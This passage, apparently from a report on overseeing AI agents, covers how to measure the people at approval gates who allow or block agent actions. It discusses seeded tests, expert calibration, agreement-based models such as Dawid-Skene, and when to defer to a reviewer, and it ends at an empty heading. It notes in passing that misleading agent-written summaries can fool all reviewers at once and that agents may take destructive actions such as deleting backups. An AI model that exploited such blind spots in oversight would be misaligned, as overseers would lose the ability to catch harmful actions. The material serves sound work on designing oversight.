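Adding cases with known answers may well improve reviewers' performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. Of the 250 ordinary trials, 10% had a target. In one condition, they mixed in 50 seeded targets, with feedback, which raised the share of trials with a target to a quarter. The students found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

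But the benefit covered only the kind of target that Becker and colleagues seeded. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the seeded targets were the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. In a later experiment, 80% of the seeded targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests.

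This fits poorly with the idea that seeding simply keeps people awake, since an alert person should find more of everything. It also fits findings on very rare threats. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

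A company that seeds only destructive database commands may train its reviewers to look for those, and then record a high sensitivity that doesn't apply to leaked passwords. It should vary the cases and regularly add new types. Becker and colleagues note that threats in real baggage may be too varied for tests to cover. The same is probably true of agent actions. However, Becker and colleagues' experiments used letters, and seeding several examples of a broad category might help people notice other cases in that category.

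The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. An organisation should therefore measure specificity as well as sensitivity, and seed test cases at a steady rate. If it tests reviewers heavily for a month and then stops, the scores will reflect how they behaved during that month. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, in Scientific American, reports that airport screeners' better performance in a set with many threats carried over to the next set, but this is weak evidence about performance over the following month.

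Seeding also takes time that reviewers could spend in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. That counts against seeding as a way to catch more cancers, but when two readers disagree, the second reading doesn't directly show which of them is right.

### Why real outcomes are a poor substitute

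Incident records don't show what share of dangerous actions a reviewer blocks, though tracking them would take less work than testing reviewers. A blocked action never runs, so nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 actions and each approves one that causes an incident. The incident log has one entry for each reviewer, even though the first blocked nine of ten dangerous actions (90% sensitivity) and the second blocked one of two (50%).

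Ranking reviewers by how few incidents they cause also rewards those who block everything, because they never cause one, and those who handle only trivial requests, because they rarely do.

Even for approved actions, the outcome may come late or never. If an agent deletes a backup, the loss may go unnoticed until someone needs to restore the data. A firewall rule that exposes a server does no damage until an attacker finds the server, which may never happen. Approving either action was a mistake. If the organisation counts an approval as correct whenever no known problem followed, it will overestimate the accuracy of reviewers who let such actions through.

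Outcomes are still useful for finding new types of danger to include in tests. An organisation can also fill some of the gap by running a random sample of blocked commands in a disposable copy of the system, or by asking specialists to judge a sample of both blocked and approved requests. If the specialists disagree, the organisation has to estimate competence without a reliable answer key.

### Cooke's classical model

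Risk analysts use a related method, called the classical model, with people who estimate uncertain quantities, such as the chance that a dam will fail. The mathematician Roger Cooke published it in 1991. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. A typical study has about ten calibration questions, all from the experts' own field (Cooke and Colson, 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*).

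For each question, an expert gives a range instead of a single number. In the common version this consists of a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. Over many questions, about 90% of the true answers should fall between the low and high values. The calibration score *C* is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least as badly as this one did, purely by chance. The information score *I* is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't win by giving enormous ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to

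*C* × *I*,

and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

Expertise alone does not guarantee statistical accuracy. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate on calibration questions, even though the questions came from their own fields.

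Researchers disagree more about whether the weights improve the combined answer. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights. A fairer test would use the questions of interest, but their answers usually stay unknown, so researchers set the weights on some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. This leaves fewer than ten questions for setting the weights.

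Robert Clemen argued in 2008, from a small set of studies, that performance weights do not outperform equal weights. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) held back one question at a time and found that both ways of combining experts did significantly better than the single best expert. This is a reason to be cautious about a router that sends every action to the reviewer with the top score.

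There seems to be a stronger case for asking calibration questions than for using the answers to set precise weights. Ten questions can reveal an expert whose ranges keep missing the truth, but they give little basis for deciding which of two good experts deserves more weight. The arithmetic of seeded tests supports the same conclusion, and a reviewer's verdict to allow or block an action contains less information than a range.

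A company could borrow more of Cooke's method by asking reviewers for the probability that an action is dangerous as well as for a verdict. It could then check whether about a tenth of the test cases that a reviewer rates at 10% are dangerous. If a reviewer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones but rates every risk too low, the company could lower that reviewer's threshold for blocking instead of replacing them. But when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below about 1%, and checking estimates that low would again take hundreds of cases.

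## Estimating reviewers from their agreements and disagreements

Known-answer tests need an answer key. An organisation without one can have several reviewers judge the same real actions and compare their verdicts. If two reviewers usually agree with each other and a third often disagrees with both, the third is probably the least accurate. The organisation can infer this without knowing which actions were dangerous. Under certain conditions this reasoning recovers each reviewer's accuracy exactly, but it can rank the best reviewer last when those conditions fail.

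### The Dawid-Skene model

Most methods of this kind descend from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which deals with errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. In its example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, according to a review of such methods, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988).

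Applied to agent actions, the model assumes that every action is either dangerous or safe, but nobody observes the true answer. It also assumes that each reviewer's confusion matrix stays the same across actions, and that reviewers' verdicts are independent given the true answer. So if one reviewer misses a dangerous action, a colleague is no more likely to miss it than any other dangerous action. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality.

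With only two possible verdicts, a confusion matrix comes down to a sensitivity *a* and a specificity *b*, and each reviewer has their own pair. Let *p* be the base rate. The probability that an action is dangerous and that the reviewers give the verdicts they gave is

*D* = *p* × (*a* for each reviewer who blocked it) × (1 − *a* for each reviewer who allowed it).

The probability that it is safe and that they give the same verdicts is

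*S* = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b* for each reviewer who blocked it) × (*b* for each reviewer who allowed it).

The likelihood of the whole record is the product of *D* + *S* over all actions, and the method looks for the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that make it as large as possible. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the general form for any number of possible answers:

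*L* = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ *π*ₖ ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

Here *π*ₖ is the share of actions whose true answer is *k*, *y*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s verdict on action *i*, and *θ*ⱼ(*k*, *y*) is the probability that reviewer *j* gives verdict *y* when the true answer is *k*.

If the organisation knew the true answers, it could simply count each reviewer's errors. If it knew the error rates, it could work out the probable answers. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm goes back and forth between the two:

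1. Start with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority verdict. Write the guess as *q*, the probability that an action is dangerous.
2. Maximization step: set the base rate to the average *q*. For each reviewer, set the sensitivity to the sum of *q* over the actions they blocked, divided by the sum of *q* over all the actions they reviewed. Set the specificity to the sum of 1 − *q* over the actions they allowed, divided by the sum of 1 − *q* over all the actions they reviewed.
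3. Expectation step: use these estimates to recalculate *q* = *D* / (*D* + *S*) for every action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are a base rate of 1%, a specificity of 95% for everyone, and sensitivities of 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. Ana and Ben block an action and Cara allows it. *D* is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.00216, *S* is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00235, and *q* is about 48%. A majority vote would label the action dangerous, but the estimated probability is only about even, because safe actions that get these three decisions are about as common as dangerous actions that do. In the next maximization step, the action counts as 0.48 of a dangerous action and 0.52 of a safe one.

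Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and no round lowers the likelihood. But it can stop at a local maximum rather than the best solution overall. It also gives no margin of error, as Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) note in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, so a reviewer who was unlucky on three cases can look the same as a bad one.

### Three reviewers worked by hand

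The calculation is short enough to do by hand if each reviewer has a single accuracy, the same for dangerous and safe actions. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *u* and *v*, they agree on a share *g* = *uv* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) of cases, which rearranges to

2*g* − 1 = (2*u* − 1)(2*v* − 1).

The quantity 2*u* − 1 is a reviewer's margin over chance. It is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara review the same actions and agree as follows:

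| Pair | Agreement (*g*) | 2*g* − 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ana and Cara | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cara | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of Ana's margin, because Ben's and Cara's margins cancel: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Ana's margin is therefore 0.8, and Ana's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36 for Ben, which means a margin of 0.6 and an accuracy of 80%. For Cara they give 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.16, which means a margin of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%, all without using any true answers.

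### What has to hold

The method needs at least three reviewers. If Ana and Ben were the only two, their 74% agreement would fit accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it would also fit 100% and 74%. Walter and Irwig make the same point about the full model by counting unknowns. Two reviewers' verdicts on an action can form four patterns, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the base rate. With three reviewers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

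The reviewers also have to be better than chance on average. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, because three people who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as three who are usually right. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that three reviewers who aren't guessing and an average margin above zero are enough in the single-accuracy model. It took decades to establish when the full model has a unique solution. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), the question was still open for extensions that include the difficulty of each case.

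Finally, the reviewers' cases have to overlap. In the version by Joglekar and colleagues, each pair must share some cases, but there don't have to be cases that all three people review. But less overlap means more cases are needed. In Bonald and Combes's formula, the number grows with the inverse square of the share that each person reviews. If everyone reviews a random half of the cases, four times as many are needed as when everyone reviews all of them.

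Escalation doesn't supply the right kind of overlap, because a specialist who sees only the actions a generalist has blocked gives no verdict on the ones the generalist allowed. Walter and Irwig show that each new stage of such a sequence adds two unknown error rates but only one new number to estimate them from. An organisation that already escalates doubtful actions will have plenty of pairs of verdicts on file, but most of them will be of little use for estimating how often each reviewer is wrong.

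### When reviewers share mistakes

Now suppose that Ben and Cara stop reading the commands and rely on a summary written by the agent. Their accuracies stay at 80% and 70%, but a misleading summary now fools both of them at once, and they agree on 80% of cases instead of 62%. Ana still reads the commands, so Ana's agreement with each of them doesn't change. The same arithmetic now gives:

| Reviewer | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
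| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 90% | about 75% |
| Ben | 80% | about 97% |
| Cara | 70% | about 82% |

The best reviewer now ranks last. A router that trusted these figures would send the work to Ben.

Combining everyone's verdicts doesn't fix the problem. If reviewers are independent, the best way to combine their verdicts is a vote that weights each person by the logarithm of accuracy / (1 − accuracy). The wrong estimates give Ben more weight than Ana and Cara together, so the combined verdict is always Ben's and is right 80% of the time. An ordinary majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and Ana alone would be right 90% of the time.

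The organisation could not detect the error from the three agreement rates, because the three wrong accuracies reproduce them exactly. Having four or more reviewers provides some extra information for testing whether the model fits, but Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power and that a poor fit can have unrelated causes, such as reviewers improving over time.

They expect shared errors to be common, since clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. Hard cases also cause shared errors, even among reviewers who have nothing else in common. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 8% of the defects in the hardest task. If three people with that success rate independently reviewed a change containing such a defect, all three would let it through almost 80% of the time. The model would then very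 probably classify the change as safe and score all three verdicts as correct.

In agent review, the summary is probably the most serious cause, because every reviewer sees the same one by default. An organisation that wants to compare reviewers should at least hide each reviewer's verdicts from the others and have some reviewers judge the raw command.

### What later models add

When there are two possible answers, the Dawid-Skene model estimates a sensitivity and a specificity for each reviewer. A 2010 model by Vikas Raykar and colleagues also estimates both, while training a classifier, a program that predicts the answer from the content of the case. Each new set of estimated answers is used to retrain the classifier, and the classifier's predictions are used in the next set of estimates. The organisation can then still learn something about a reviewer from an action that nobody else reviewed,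 because it can compare the reviewer's answer with the classifier's prediction.

GLAD, from 2009, adds the difficulty of each case. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling text with language models, gives its formula for the probability that a reviewer is right:

1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*)),

where *α* is the reviewer's ability and *β* is how easy the case is. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1 and 55% of the time when *β* is 0.1. This stops the model from blaming a reviewer who happened to get the hard cases. But the person with the higher ability is the better choice for every case, however easy or hard. GLAD can't represent a manager who is better at routine actions and an engineer who is better at database actions, unless the organisation fits it separately to each kind.

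MACE (2013) assumes that a reviewer either knows the answer to a case or guesses. A reviewer who knows the answer to 60% of cases and tosses a coin for the rest will be right 80% of the time. The model suits approval gates quite well, since some reviewers read some requests and approve the others unread, though their guess is always to approve rather than a coin toss. A reviewer who reads 60% of requests, judges those perfectly and approves the rest unread will approve every good request (100% specificity) and catch 60% of the bad ones (60% sensitivity).

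*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) extends MACE to estimate how reliable each annotator is on each case. An annotator is a person or program that labels data. One part of the model predicts the right label from the text, and another uses the text and the annotator's identity to predict whether that annotator will be right. The tests included simulated annotators, some of them narrow experts who were always right about one category and much less reliable on the others. A single overall score would make such an expert look unreliable. The model detected these differences and predicted labels better than earlier methods.

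But this model has many more quantities to estimate. Li and colleagues found it hard to train from scratch, so they started it from the answers from a simpler method, such as a majority vote or Dawid-Skene. If reviewers share mistakes, those starting answers will contain them.

CROWDLAB is simpler. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, take any trained classifier and average its predictions with the annotators' labels, giving more weight to whichever seems more trustworthy. An annotator's weight is

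1 − (1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*),

where *s* is how often the annotator agrees with others on shared cases and *m* is how often the most common label is right, judged by majority vote.

This formula would fail at an approval gate. With a base rate of 1%, three reviewers with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would agree with one another on about 90% of actions, but "allow" would match the majority verdict on about 98%. All three would get negative weights, although they are far more useful than someone who always approves. Like overall accuracy, the baseline rates constant approval too highly when few actions should be blocked.

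### How the methods compare

Goh and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. To make the task realistic, they added annotators from least to most accurate until every image had at least one label, which took 511 annotators. They took a majority vote for each image, then used each method to find the images where the vote was wrong. The table shows how many times more errors each method's most suspect images contained than a random sample would. These results are for the weaker of two classifiers.

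| Method | 100 most suspect images | 500 most suspect images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of annotators who agree | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Dawid-Skene with the classifier as an extra annotator | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| GLAD | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| Classifier alone | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| CROWDLAB | 17.8 | 11.8 |

Dawid-Skene found about twice as many errors as simple agreement did. CROWDLAB found even more, although the classifier alone did slightly better on the 100 most suspect images. The researchers worked at Cleanlab, which publishes the CROWDLAB software, so an independent comparison would be useful.

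Dawid-Skene performed worse when the researchers added the classifier as another annotator. A likely reason is that they had trained the classifier on the majority vote, so it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. An automated check trained on reviewers' past verdicts would have the same flaw. It would not be an independent extra reviewer, because it would tend to agree with the people it learned from even when they were wrong.

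The classifier also learned from thousands of examples of the same ten categories. An agent's most dangerous action may well be unlike anything in the record, so I expect a classifier to help less there. It might be safer to use one to pick out past approvals for a specialist to look at again.

On other data, these models have less of an advantage over a majority vote. Bonald and Combes ran several algorithms on six public data sets with known answers, and any algorithm clearly beat the majority on only two of them. On ratings of web pages, the majority was wrong 14% of the time and the best algorithms 2%. When people judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority was wrong 10% of the time and the researchers' own algorithm 38%. The researchers had removed everyone with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise no algorithm consistently matched the majority. An approval gate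 with a few new reviewers would have the same shortage of labels per reviewer for a while.

### Recent uses and the role of known answers

Researchers now often use the Dawid-Skene model to combine labels from language models. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two models sort about 35,000 code comments by the kind of task AI had helped with. The models gave the same label to 67% of the comments.

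Two annotators are too few to tell from their agreements alone who is right. The researchers therefore used 400 human-labelled comments to set the starting estimates and kept another 100 to check the result. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the combined labels scored 0.70 against the human labels for the type of task and 0.81 for the way AI had contributed. The two people who labelled the comments had agreed with each other about as well before settling their differences, scoring 0.76 for the type of task and 0.66 for AI's contribution.

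The method may have done worse on rare categories. People put 26 of the 500 comments (5%) under finding and fixing bugs, but only 388 of the 27,581 combined labels (1.4%) were in that category. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The method may have assigned many comments from a rare category to more common ones, which at an approval gate would mean counting dangerous actions as safe.

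*BayesPath* (2026) applies the model to a single AI observer that looks at each tissue slide many times. The method recovered the observer's main confusions, such as reading heart as muscle, without any true labels. It scales the votes so that all the looks at one slide together count as one vote. That seems wise, because repeated answers from the same model aren't independent.

Known answers can also screen people before the model combines their labels. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) hired online workers to label about 15,000 video clips in batches of 20. Experts had already labelled two of the clips in each batch. The researchers threw out any batch in which the worker did badly on those two, and merged the remaining labels with Dawid-Skene.

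As well as screening reviewers at an approval gate, the organisation could use seeded tests in the EM algorithm, keeping *q* fixed at 1 for a test it knows to be dangerous and at 0 for one it knows to be safe. A few such cases rule out the mirror-image solution in which everyone is usually wrong. They can also expose shared mistakes. In 30 tests, a reviewer with 97% accuracy would make less than one error on average, while Ben, whose true accuracy is 80%, would make about six. If Ben and Cara take the same 100 tests, they will both be wrong on about 15, while independent reviewers with the same accuracies would both be wrong on about 6.

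Without such a check, removing the person who disagrees most is risky. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes software that plans which annotators will share cases and scores each annotator by their agreement with others and with their own earlier labels. In a project on Chinese news, replacing one low-scoring annotator with a high-scoring one raised average agreement from 0.396 to 0.465, where 1 is perfect. The researchers take this as a sign of better data, and it may be, but agreement also rises when the person removed was the only one who was right. If Ana left the group in which Ben and Cara share mistakes, average agreement would rise from 73% to 80%.

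### Disagreement that is not error

Two reviewers can understand an action equally well and still give different verdicts because they weigh misses against false alarms differently. Suppose both think a deletion has a 2% chance of doing harm. One believes a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so this reviewer blocks any action with a risk above about 1%, including the deletion. The other believes a miss is 20 times as bad, which gives a threshold of almost 5%, and allows the deletion.

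The Dawid-Skene model assumes one true answer, so when two reviewers disagree because they apply different standards, it must count one verdict as wrong, usually the minority one. A cautious reviewer among relaxed colleagues therefore gets a low specificity estimate, and a relaxed reviewer among cautious colleagues gets a low sensitivity estimate. Walter and Irwig warn that observers who often disagree with the majority may be using different criteria and be no less accurate.

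They also give an example in which three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that one reader had more misses and more false alarms than the other two. Nobody could tell whether that reader was less accurate or had used a different diagnostic strategy despite attempts to standardise the definitions. The other two might also have shared errors.

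An organisation can remove some of this ambiguity by setting the cost ratio itself, since reviewers arguably shouldn't each decide alone how much risk to accept. Asking reviewers for probabilities also helps. If two reviewers both answer 2% but reach different verdicts, a clear policy might resolve the disagreement, whereas more training in databases won't.

Some actions may have no true answer. Whether an agent may offer a customer a refund without asking depends on what the company wants. If the company has never decided, the model will still estimate an answer, but it will be little more than the prevailing opinion among the reviewers.

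### How much overlap it takes

Approval gates usually collect only one verdict per action, so an organisation that wants to use these methods has to collect extra verdicts for comparison. The formulas of Joglekar and colleagues can be used to estimate how many it needs.

In the example with independent reviewers, estimating Ana's 90% accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 955 actions that all three people review. Each action needed one review anyway, so this adds about 1,910 reviews. With known answers, about 140 cases would be enough to estimate Ana's accuracy that precisely, and about 700 reviews would be enough to estimate all three people's accuracy to within 5 points. The 955 shared actions give slightly more precise estimates than that for Ben and Cara, but they take about four times as many reviews in total.

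If people at a company review 200 actions a day and two colleagues each also review the same random tenth of them, the daily workload rises by 20%. Collecting 955 shared actions would take 48 working days and give one accuracy figure for each of three people, on one kind of action.

Estimating sensitivity on its own takes far more data, because dangerous actions are rare. In the X-ray study, the model estimated that about 5% of the men, or roughly 90, had the condition. Even with three readings of all 1,692 X-rays, the best reader's estimated sensitivity was 76%, plus or minus about 22 points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 33,000 X-rays, each read three times, and even more at a base rate of 1%.

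A classifier can reduce the number of labels needed. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (Liao, Kar and Fidler, 2021) simulated the labelling of about 126,000 images and asked for another label only where a mistake still seemed likely. This method reached 80% accuracy with 0.35 labels per image, about a seventh of what a Dawid-Skene model needed without a classifier. That accuracy is far too low for dangerous actions, and the method saves labels partly by avoiding the overlap that shows who is reliable. The paper also found that simulations with purely random errors were too optimistic, because real people confuse particular categories with one another.

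Overlap is much more efficient for measuring false alarms, because safe actions are plentiful. The same 1,692 X-rays were enough to estimate the best two readers' specificities, both about 99%, to within a percentage point. A company could have colleagues double-check a small random sample of ordinary actions to estimate each reviewer's specificity, and use its seeded tests mainly for dangerous cases. It could also send more of the overlap to actions that an automated check considers risky, where real dangers should be more common, but the resulting figures would describe reviewers' performance on those actions and not on routine ones.

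## Deciding whether a person should review at all

Knowing what each reviewer is good at also helps with the earlier decision of whether to involve a person at all. Review takes time, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the automated check can make the outcome worse. The oldest method for this decision uses only the program's confidence score. Later methods also account for how well the person would do.

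### Handing over the uncertain cases

An obvious policy is to hand over whatever the program is unsure of. Chow worked out the best way to do this for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and handing over a case costs a fixed amount *c*, which is less than one half. If the program's most probable answer has probability *m*, giving that answer costs 1 − *m* on average. The program should therefore hand over the case when

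*m* ≤ 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.2, the program answers only when it is more than 80% sure. At an approval gate, it would send a person every action with a 20% to 80% chance of being dangerous.

The rule depends on good probability estimates, which neural networks often fail to provide. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that the program doesn't need exact probabilities. With *c* at 0.2, the program treats an action that is 88% likely to be dangerous the same as one that is 96% likely, since both are above 80%. The paper's method trains classifiers to judge only which side of each threshold a case falls on.

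### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every handover, whoever receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores whether the person would do any better. For example, a program that detects skin cancer may have low confidence on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. It should also hand over cases more readily when they involve illnesses the doctor knows well.

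Their alternative is learning to defer, in which the program learns from the reviewer's record as well as its own. For each case *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the program defers to the reviewer and 0 if it decides by itself. Training tries to minimise the loss of the whole system:

∑ᵢ [(1 − *s*ᵢ) × (program's loss on case *i*) + *s*ᵢ × (reviewer's loss on case *i*)].

Madras and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to the older one when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case. So an organisation that hands over cases based on confidence alone in effect assumes that its reviewer is equally good at all of them.

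If the loss is simply the number of wrong verdicts, the best rule for one reviewer is short. Let *r* be the probability that the reviewer is right about cases like this one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the program should defer when

*m* ≤ *r*.

A check that is 70% sure should defer to someone who is right 90% of the time on such cases, but not to someone who is right half the time. If each review has a cost *c*, the reviewer has to be better by at least that margin, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, explain. (Choosing among several reviewers is harder, and is a separate problem.)

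The reviewer may have information that the program lacks, such as a customer's phone request to delete their account. The program then has to learn which kinds of cases the reviewer handles well without the information that helps the reviewer decide correctly.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, each of which should reduce the loss a little. The number of wrong verdicts is a poor guide for these adjustments because a small one usually changes no verdict, so the count stays the same until a verdict flips, then jumps. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function they use in place of the loss they care about.

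Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. At an approval gate, the program would divide a total of 1 among "safe", "dangerous" and "defer", then choose the option with the largest share. Its loss on each training case is

−log(share for the true answer) − log(share for "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the reviewer was right about that case. The program therefore gains by putting weight on "defer" where the reviewer tends to be right.

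A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as the best possible rule. Suppose 70% of some kind of action are safe and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The surrogate loss is lowest when the three shares are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 90, or 37%, 16% and 47%. The "defer" share is the largest, so the program defers. If the reviewer is right only half the time, the ratio is 70 : 30 : 50 and the shares are 47%, 20% and 33%, so the program allows the action. In general, the "defer" share is largest exactly when *r* is greater than *m*, which is also when the best rule defers.

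The consistency guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that it may not mean much otherwise. Later work, such as *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), looks for surrogates that also work for a limited family of models, provided some model in the family could, together with the reviewer, make no errors. Liu and colleagues also report that adding a review cost to the standard surrogates makes the classifier learn less well, though researchers have since found remedies.

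A simpler approach is to train the check as usual, train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and compare the two. But some of the check's training then goes toward cases that the reviewer will handle. Mozannar and Sontag tested both approaches on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated reviewer who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training images, their method was right 70% of the time and the simpler one 62%. When they used the full training set and varied how many categories the reviewer knew, the average gap was about one percentage point.

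In a test based on labels from real people, the paper's method was right 96.3% of the time and the simpler method 95.1%. But the paper's method sent 48% of the images to the person, compared with 21% for the simpler one. Its training loss included no penalty for review, so training did not discourage frequent reviews. An organisation that copied this set-up could more than double its reviewers' work for about one extra correct answer per hundred cases.

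Combining a program with a reviewer can also make a bias worse. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive with how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the program alone, 3 for a simulated reviewer alone, and 45 when the simpler approach divided the tweets between them. An approval gate could similarly raise most of its false alarms on one team's work, so it makes sense to measure errors for the combined system.

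All these methods need training cases for which the organisation knows both the true answer and the reviewer's verdict, and approval gates produce few of them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a similar problem, in which the system learns whether a language model's answer was right only if a person reviews it. Seeded tests would provide both the true answer and the verdict, but a company is likely to have hundreds of them rather than thousands. For most approval gates, estimating a few probabilities and costs and working out the decision directly is probably more realistic.

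### Working out the decision with costs

For agent actions, the rule above must weigh a missed dangerous action more heavily than a false alarm. If it only counts wrong verdicts, it will not defer to a careful reviewer when dangerous actions are rare, because a check that allows everything is then right more often than the reviewer. Accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers for the same reason.

Suppose an action has a 3% chance of being dangerous. Allowing a dangerous action causes a loss of 100, blocking a safe one causes a loss of 5, and a review adds a loss of 0.5, all in the same unit. Without a reviewer, the average loss is 0.03 × 100 = 3.00 if the organisation allows the action and 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 if it blocks it, so the organisation should allow the action.

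Now add a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. The average cost is

0.03 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.5 = 1.34,

which is less than half the cost of allowing the action unreviewed. If the reviewer catches only 10% of dangerous actions and everything else stays the same, the cost is 3.44. That is worse than having no review.

A reviewer with the same false-alarm rate must catch about a quarter of dangerous actions to be worth asking about this one. The paid testers in Anthropic's trial blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, so they would not meet that threshold.

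The answer also depends on how likely the action is to be dangerous:

| Chance that the action is dangerous | Allow | Block | Reviewer who catches 80% | Reviewer who catches 10% | Cheapest option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 0.85 | 1.20 | Allow |
| 3% | 3.00 | 4.85 | 1.34 | 3.44 | Ask the better reviewer |
| 20% | 20.00 | 4.00 | 4.70 | 18.70 | Block |

With these costs, the better reviewer is worth asking when the chance of danger is between about 0.9% and 17%. Below that range, the review costs more than it saves, and above it, the reviewer's misses do more harm than blocking everything. For a perfect reviewer, the range would be 0.5% to 90%. For the reviewer who catches 10%, allowing or blocking without review is always cheaper.

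An organisation that assumes its reviewers are perfect will therefore send them many actions that it should have blocked. For an action with a 3% chance of being dangerous, a better estimate of the reviewer's catch rate would help more than a better estimate of the danger. The 3% is well inside the better reviewer's range, so an error of a percentage point wouldn't change the decision, but whether the reviewer catches 10% or 80% of dangerous actions would.

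### Uncertainty and stakes

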